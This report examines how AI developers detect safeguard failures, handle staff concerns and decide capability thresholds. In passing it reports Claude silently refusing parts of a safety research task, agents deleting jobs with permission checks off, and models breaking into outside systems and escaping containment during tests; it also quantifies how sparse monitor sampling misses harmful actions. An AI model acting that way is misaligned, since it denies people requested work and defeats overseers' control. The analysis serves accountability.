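In April 2026, the month Anthropic closed the gap, someone outside the company told it about another problem on the platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They had then used models that were not part of their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had held back from general release.

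The route had been open for several weeks, and The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or get into the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz also thinks work on biological weapons was unlikely, and would worry more about distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

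Anthropic took several weeks to discover the misuse and then 90 minutes to contain it. An alert on the first unusual use of the key could have saved weeks, far more than a faster response would have.

Anthropic reported the two problems as separate incidents, but staff may have discovered both together, since an investigation of contractors' access in April could easily have led them to the missing classifiers.

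### Which channels have caught which faults

Anthropic has disclosed enough other faults for a rough comparison of how it finds them. All the faults in the table except the break-ins during cybersecurity tests come from the August Risk Report, as Mowshowitz and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describe it. Anthropic covered the break-ins in separate posts.

| Fault | How Anthropic found out | How long it took |
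|---|---|---|
| Contractors misused an API key | Outside tip | Several weeks |
| Unmonitored AI agents worked on a sensitive computing cluster | One of them deleted a large number of jobs | Until the damage occurred |
| Filters let unsuitable transcripts into training data | Investigation of a recent model's behaviour | Several model generations |
| Claude refused parts of a safety research task without making this clear | Staff read the research notebook | Three days |
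| Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests | Review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about seven months |

Routine automated monitoring did not raise the first alarm in any of these five cases, but it can still be useful. Faults that monitoring catches within minutes usually stay small and may never appear in a public report, so a list of notable failures will tend to contain the ones it missed.

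Limited coverage is part of the explanation. Anthropic has two automated monitors that check its internal use of Claude after the fact. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they check all of some kinds of traffic from common agent software, 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, and only 0.2% of most other traffic in which models use tools. According to the commentary, this last category includes all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating.

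With a random sample of 0.2%, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. An agent that took 100 harmful actions would have only about an 18% chance of having any of them selected, unless another monitor flagged its work. After selection, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, but that it also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of Anthropic's tests.

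Some activity is not monitored at all. The agents in the table belonged to an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. Old instructions caused the main agent to start others with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. With the classifier gap, by contrast, the company could go back to the transcripts.

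Monitoring that takes less computation could widen coverage. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which a short instruction after each answer has Claude assess whether the conversation is potentially harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It works only where the company has switched it on, and its published scores measure agreement with another classifier, so they would not reveal a kind of misuse that both miss.

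Tests have improved too. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated attack system that the company compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The system should help Anthropic find weaknesses in the classifiers sooner, but neither it nor the bounty hunters would necessarily reveal that a platform had no classifiers. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

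The outside tip was the only channel in the table that did not depend on Anthropic looking in the right place. Companies can make tips more likely by giving outsiders an easy way to report problems, but they can't control when tips arrive. A tip about the classifier gap was never very likely, because a contractor who received a dangerous answer would have had to know that Anthropic meant to block it.

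### What other developers disclose

One of Anthropic's stated reasons for publishing these failures is that other companies may then look for similar gaps in their own safeguards. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and of the gaps in its own monitoring come closest to Anthropic's disclosure of its classifier gap. But Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the incident private. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about its classifier gap for much longer, so its disclosure is a stronger sign of candour.

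One company's disclosure can also lead another to find its own faults. After OpenAI published its first account of the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews.

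The lack of similar disclosures from other developers is weak evidence about their safeguards. Public lists can also be far from complete. California alleges this of OpenAI's, and Anthropic removed at least one incident entirely from the public version of its August report. Mowshowitz criticises many of Anthropic's arguments, but the report moderately improved his view of the company because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected it to reveal them all.

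Staff who notice a problem may not recognise how serious it is. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that one of its internal teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models as early as late May 2026, nearly two months before the company disclosed the break-in. Nobody escalated the finding as significant. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had also noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. He had asked this in an earlier letter, but Anthropic's reply did not address it.

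## How staff concerns are reported, recorded and escalated

OpenAI's missed warning in May 2026 shows why developers need procedures for passing a finding from the person who notices it to someone with the power to act. Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs. The procedures also have to protect the people who use them, because an employee who reports a breach may be accusing a manager or delaying a release that colleagues have spent months on.

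### One report's path through Anthropic

Anthropic has a written policy for handling suspected breaches of its RSP. It published the first version in December 2025. According to Anthropic's log of changes, it released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, describes two other channels for staff: an emergency alert system for incidents that may involve harmful use of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

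Suppose that, a month before Anthropic closed the gap, an engineer had noticed the setting that switched off the biological weapons classifiers for contractors. The engineer might not have been sure that the setting breached the RSP, because Anthropic promises there to maintain its classifiers but doesn't mention the contractors' platforms.

Under the February revision, the engineer could make an informal inquiry, which would not start an investigation, or file a formal report. A formal report goes to a case manager and then to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who runs the RSP, or to another leader. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the first version of the policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting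 tool.

The RSP's rules on investigation and record-keeping would then apply. The board would hear about the engineer's report in the next quarterly update in any case. If the investigation confirmed a breach with a material safety risk, as it surely would have here, the board would hear promptly.

The quarterly update is a useful check because it covers reports that the investigator has rejected. A director who saw that the RSO had dismissed a report of missing classifiers within two days could ask why. That only works if the updates are detailed enough to prompt the question, and Anthropic doesn't publish them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets regular briefings on Risk Reports, but Anthropic has not similarly promised to tell it about noncompliance reports.

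### Weak points in Anthropic's design

The informal route probably brings in questions that staff would otherwise keep to themselves. Many suspected breaches turn out to be misunderstandings, and a short conversation can settle them without anyone having to accuse a colleague. But the answer might be wrong, and because Anthropic's duties to investigate, keep a record and tell the board apply to reports, the directors would probably never hear about the question. Three engineers in different teams could each ask about the same odd setting and be told that it was meant for internal use, without anyone connecting the conversations. A one-line log of each inquiry, with a count in the quarterly update, would fix most of this with little effort.

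The choice of investigator is a more serious problem. Under Anthropic's RSP, the RSO oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. The RSO also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, decides how to interpret the policy, and receives reports of noncompliance. If an employee reported that a model had been released without a required safeguard, the RSO could end up investigating a release he had approved, and could interpret the policy as not having required the safeguard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, auditors should not audit their own work.

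There is a reasonable case for sending reports to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who knows the policy better than almost anyone and has the authority to get a fault fixed the same day. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in December 2025, is a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. An employee who doesn't trust the RSO can choose another recipient, and at least one of the alternatives must be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO.

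This arrangement works well for honest mistakes that the RSO would be glad to hear about. It works less well when the report implies that the RSO made the mistake, because the employee has to notice the conflict of interest and find a way to avoid it. Anthropic could have someone else investigate by default and still consult the RSO for his expertise.

Anthropic has changed its rule on who receives complaints about the RSO's conduct. AIWI found that under the first version of the noncompliance policy, these complaints went directly to Anthropic's president. Under RSP 3.4, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic says the February revision aligns the noncompliance policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, and it has recorded no change to the reporting clause since then.

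The same person could satisfy both the old rule and the new one, although the new one sounds more independent. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also served on its board. She co-founded the company with Kaplan, and her brother Dario is the chief executive, who signs off Risk Reports together with the RSO. Requiring the recipient to be a director from outside management would remove the doubt about independence. It is also unclear when the new rule applies. The engineer's report about missing classifiers would concern a technical fault and might not count as a report about the RSO's conduct, even though he is responsible for carrying out the policy.

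The policy is also narrow because it covers only the RSP. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not published. In December 2025 Anthropic also published a *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53, and it describes the RSP as voluntary. A breach of the compliance framework might therefore break California law when a breach of the RSP alone might not, but the anonymous channel on the Transparency Hub is specifically for the RSP. An engineer who finds a missing safeguard shouldn't have to work out which document covers it before choosing where to report it.

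### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's policy covers much more, including harassment, fraud and theft as well as AI safety. The *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January, divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can raise either kind anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline that the company opened in April 2024. The Compliance team runs the hotline and can send questions to the person reporting without learning who they are.

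| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or company policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | An investigator, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Method | Documents and interviews | Review; "not considered a formal investigation" |
| First reply | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline |
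| Update | Within 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | When the review ends |
| Possible escalation | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The lighter track suits many safety concerns. If a researcher thinks a safeguard is too weak and a manager thinks it is adequate, neither has done anything wrong. A review mainly needs to establish whether the people who decided had heard the researcher's argument, and a round of formal interviews might discourage others from raising similar doubts.

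OpenAI's separation of AI safety concerns from misconduct is a poor fit for breaches of its safety framework. The company lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as its first example of an AI safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose a tester learns that OpenAI released a model before finishing a promised evaluation. The report belongs on the review track if someone forgot the evaluation, but calls for an investigation if a manager knowingly skipped it. The tester knows only that the results are missing, and it would take an investigation to find out why.

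OpenAI also promises in the Preparedness Framework to investigate potential noncompliance, which is hard to reconcile with a review that it says is not a formal investigation. The two documents would be consistent if Compliance treated each possible breach as misconduct until it learned the cause. The tester could argue for that on legal grounds, because OpenAI counts any violation of law as misconduct and SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks. But the policy contains no instruction to handle reports this way.

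OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic in who handles reports. Its Compliance team doesn't approve model releases, so it is less likely to be reviewing its own decisions. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed the team's larger role and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived.

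AIWI also found gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. Employees who disagree with the outcome have no appeal and no stated right to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy also omits some SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on that.

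OpenAI's policy also applies to contractors, but it asks those who work for another company to report misconduct to that employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". If workers at a data-labelling firm found a way into unreleased models, as happened at Anthropic, a colleague who noticed would normally report it to the firm, which could lose its contract if OpenAI found out.

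Neither track would necessarily have helped in May 2026. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion first and to escalate those that need more attention. Escalation therefore depends on someone recognising that a concern is serious, and the team that saw the models communicating apparently did not. For findings of that kind, a fixed rule about what staff must escalate would probably help more than a better hotline. OpenAI's newer automatic alerts work in a similar way.

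### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

The other three large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have disclosed less. In January 2026, AIWI wrote that they had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Google has a public code of conduct that describes reporting channels, prohibits retaliation and covers the extended workforce as well as employees. Meta's code has similar provisions and refers to a separate "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find a public copy. xAI had published no policy, though it said its employees were protected if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

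Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a survey. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains their answers. The table combines these answers with the published policies.

| Developer | Public document | Does it cover breaches of the safety framework? | Deadlines for such a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy for RSP breaches | Yes | "Promptly"; no number of days |
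| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes, on one of two tracks | None on the safety track |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90, by its own account |
| Meta | Code of conduct | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI | None | Only breaches of law, by its own account | None, by its own account |

In its survey answers, Google DeepMind described the strictest deadlines of the five companies, and staff can apparently go to regulators if the company misses them. xAI's answers described the weakest system. Its policy covered violations of law but not of its safety framework, a gap that SB 53 has since narrowed.

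These are companies' descriptions of documents that outsiders mostly can't read, so they are weaker evidence than a published policy. Some of the answers are also too uniform to be very useful. All four companies said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. According to AIWI, however, OpenAI's public policy gives no details that would demonstrate such independence. None of the four claimed to offer specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, to employees who had suffered retaliation.

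Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave average scores of 4.9 to Google, 4.8 to OpenAI, 4.7 to Anthropic, 2.2 to Meta and 1.0 to xAI, with individual items scored out of 10. The first three are too close to rank. The scores also date from before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, so they are more useful for showing how far behind Meta and xAI were.

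### Missing figures

When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy in December 2025, no AI company regularly published the number of reports it received or their outcomes. Anthropic had promised to monitor its compliance with its reporting policy, including through internal and external reviews. AIWI believed no other frontier developer had publicly made such a promise. During a review with METR, Anthropic had also shared some information about how much staff used its reporting system, but only informally.

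Without such figures, it is hard to tell a working reporting system from an unused one. If Anthropic's board received no reports in a quarter, there might have been no breaches, or staff might have raised concerns in ordinary meetings or been afraid to report them. A count of reports would help, especially alongside the share that were anonymous, since staff who trust a system are more willing to give their names. A company could publish both numbers without revealing anything about its models, although a small company might have to combine several quarters to protect the people who reported.

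Outsiders would also need to know how many reports the company confirmed, how long they took and what it changed as a result. OpenAI plans a follow-up 30 to 45 days after some misconduct investigations to find out whether the person needs support or has suffered retaliation. That is good practice, and a company could easily follow up on the fault itself in the same way. If the engineer's report had led Anthropic to restore the missing classifiers, someone could submit a dangerous test question a month later to see whether the classifiers blocked it.

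### OpenAI's exit agreements

A written policy can't show whether people feel safe using it. The best-documented evidence on that comes from agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until May 2024, which included non-disparagement clauses forbidding them to criticise the company.

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements became public. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and he refused to sign the agreement. He expected to lose equity he had already earned, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreements barred people from criticising OpenAI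 for life and from acknowledging that the agreements existed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the exit agreements let the company take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms. OpenAI told current and former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and promised to release former employees from them, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

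This is strong evidence because it rests on contracts and on changes that OpenAI made in response. But it concerns public criticism by former employees, and doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a concern internally. The clauses also mean that few public complaints before May 2024 would be weak evidence that OpenAI's staff had few concerns. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and they could not have disclosed that they had.

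Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and was happy for people to say they had signed them. In its current RSP, Anthropic promises that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. OpenAI said in the 2025 survey that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. It still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026). This makes it unclear what they can publish in a warning, since the evidence for a safety concern may itself be confidential.

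In July 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with its workers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relies on a Washington Post report, says they alleged that the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and had made workers give up their right to whistleblower rewards. If true, this was more serious than a ban on public criticism because it would have discouraged reports to the authorities. OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC could check the allegations against the contracts, but AIWI found no public record of whether it took action.

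### The "Right to Warn" letter and Leopold Aschenbrenner

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

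The letter is evidence of what some insiders believed, but it doesn't document a particular report that a company mishandled. All four signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously, which suggests that they thought being named was risky. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name and still leads a team there. His experience counts against the idea that signing meant losing one's job, though one person's experience can't establish that others at Google DeepMind would be safe.

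Of these cases, Leopold Aschenbrenner's comes closest to an allegation of retaliation for an internal warning. OpenAI dismissed him from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said OpenAI had given him a formal warning for sharing with board members a memo he had written criticising its security. He said the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked a document on safety planning, which he had sent to outside researchers for comments. He maintained that the document contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

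Outsiders can't tell which of the two conflicting statements is right, because the memo, the warning and the dismissal letter are not public. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a valid complaint about a leak and also be quicker to act on it against someone who has annoyed its managers. An independent investigator would want to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar documents. The case also shows why an appeal outside the management chain matters. Under OpenAI's current policy, both unauthorised disclosure to outsiders and retaliation are misconduct, so a similar dispute could produce two opposing reports about the same document.

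### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 AIWI began a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Some other companies were supportive. The letter is only slight evidence of how that company treats its staff, because the dispute was with an outside group and readers cannot assess the company's side without the letter's text or the company's name.

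The most widely read account of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios in *Scoop* and reported that the post had passed 115 million views. The headline called Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not describe a breach of the RSP, an ignored internal report or retaliation. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process" in future.

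Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up that money supports his sincerity. His case differs from Kokotajlo's, though, because Coxon lost shares he had not yet earned, as anyone who resigned that early would, while OpenAI's terms threatened shares Kokotajlo already owned. Coxon also kept his OpenAI equity, but he criticised both companies, so that equity is not an obvious source of bias against Anthropic.

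*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

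Hubinger's reply is better evidence about speaking up at Anthropic than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger still had a job there to lose. It suggests that at least some staff feel able to criticise the company openly. But Hubinger is a well-known researcher and was commenting on the company's overall direction. A junior employee who wants to report that a manager skipped a test is less protected by reputation, and so has a greater need for a reporting procedure that works.

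## Who decides that a capability threshold has been crossed

Staff who object to a release often disagree with the company's decision about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and what follows from that. These decisions depend heavily on judgment because no single test can settle whether a model would "significantly help" someone build a weapon. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

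| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff, who compile a Capabilities Report and, past a threshold, a Safeguards Report |
| Who challenges it | Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders | The SAG, which can ask for more tests or outside opinions |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a delegate |
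| Who hears about it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), after approval | The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
| Who can overrule | The board and LTBT must approve in one special case | The board can reverse a decision; the SSC can delay a release |
| What the company records | The Risk Report and staff comments on it | Reports to the SAG, and the SAG's decision and reasoning |

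### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic sets out most of its threshold decisions in its Risk Reports. After the experts draft a report, other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and these comments. Once both have approved the report, they must promptly send it, the comments and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

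Passing the comments on to the board is good practice. If a biologist at Anthropic thought the weapons tests were too easy and the two executives disagreed, the directors would still see her objection. But they would see it only after the decision, when changing course might mean withdrawing a model that customers already use. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the board no specific power to reverse the decision. However, a board can normally overrule or replace a chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

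Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. The extra approval makes sense because every developer could use this argument at once, and the total risk would keep rising.

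If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk and relies even partly on this argument, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. But it needs the board's and LTBT's approval only if the argument plays a "major role". The RSP doesn't specify who judges that, but the RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so the executives could decide whether their own decision needs approval.

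When Anthropic releases a public model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of the risks. For a model that it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The RSO approves the relevant deployment decisions, but the RSP's steps for staff comments and board notification apply to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. Anthropic may follow similar steps anyway, and it briefs the LTBT regularly.

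### Who defines the threshold

The executives also influence what counts as crossing a threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

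The July revision specified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing, because the overall pace would not have risen. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without the tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, they would have doubled the speed of progress without crossing the threshold. This reading is defensible, since the company wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

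If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to get outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. If the company also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, also propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines the thresholds. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

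Deciding that a model had crossed a threshold used to have more fixed consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic must now explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. This gives the chief executive and the RSO more discretion both before and after they find that a model has crossed a threshold.

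### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous abilities. If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report and recommends release, further tests or stronger protections.

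Test scores inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as past a threshold when the company could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. This rule is useful in ambiguous cases because doubt leads to more caution.

OpenAI applied the rule to its Astra model in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities, and told the public the next day. Staff then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a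 well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. The evidence is fairly detailed, and the announcements of the designation and the release explain why OpenAI thought Astra had crossed the threshold. But they mention neither the SAG nor the SSC, and an outsider cannot learn from them what the SAG recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

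The SAG has little independence from the people it advises. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decisions for the group. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". This prevents a slow committee from blocking an urgent decision, but it also lets an executive go ahead without advice that might be unwelcome.

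OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. But the company does not specifically promise to record when and why leadership rejected the SAG's advice. A log listing each recommendation beside the final decision would show directors how often the two differed.

### The SSC's power to delay a release

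When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which was supposed to oversee these decisions, in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the directors in charge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier*. That September, the company made the SSC an independent board committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair, and three other members, none of them OpenAI executives. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

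The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured into a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit. The SSC now belongs to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, explains that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the SSC require safeguards and halt releases. The agreements also require the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions.

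Some evidence suggests that the SSC uses its power. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, because a committee that never delayed anything might be a formality. But outsiders can't judge whether the SSC intervened in the right cases without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why.

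Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has enough resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help oversee the corporation. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The SSC may have staff who haven't been publicly disclosed, but the concern is reasonable because a part-time director who receives a long technical report shortly before a release will struggle to find what its writers missed.

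The SSC also depends on what OpenAI's managers tell it. It is unclear whether they told the committee about failures to contain models before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation into the break-in. The committee's power to delay a release would not have helped much in that case, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke out and had not released them.

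### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 a dispute arose over who was gathering OpenAI's evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

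OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the response to its article on 18 August. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

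Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, but they differ on whether the result is still a team. The change did not necessarily breach the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't specify which team must compile the reports for the SAG.

Whether someone still looks at the risks together matters more for threshold decisions. Constantin thought no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI has warned that a model with advanced hacking skills and the ability to work for long periods without direction might evade its monitoring, which could make every other risk harder to track. A biology specialist could then trust a test result that a cybersecurity specialist would know to question. Jain or the SAG could make that connection, but only if the separate leaders report their doubts along with their scores.

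### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large developers described their procedures more briefly in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind relied on internal governance bodies to accept a model's safety case before general release if the model had passed a threshold. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI planned to make particular people responsible for reducing each major risk. These descriptions roughly identify the decision-makers but give much less detail about who could overrule them.

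### Reviewing past decisions

Approving a release is different from reviewing whether past approvals were sound. The review is like checking a weather forecaster's accuracy by going back over a year of forecasts and counting how often it rained on days given a 10% chance of rain. A company could use the management review that ISO/IEC 42001 requires to check, in a similar way, whether its process has been producing correct threshold decisions.

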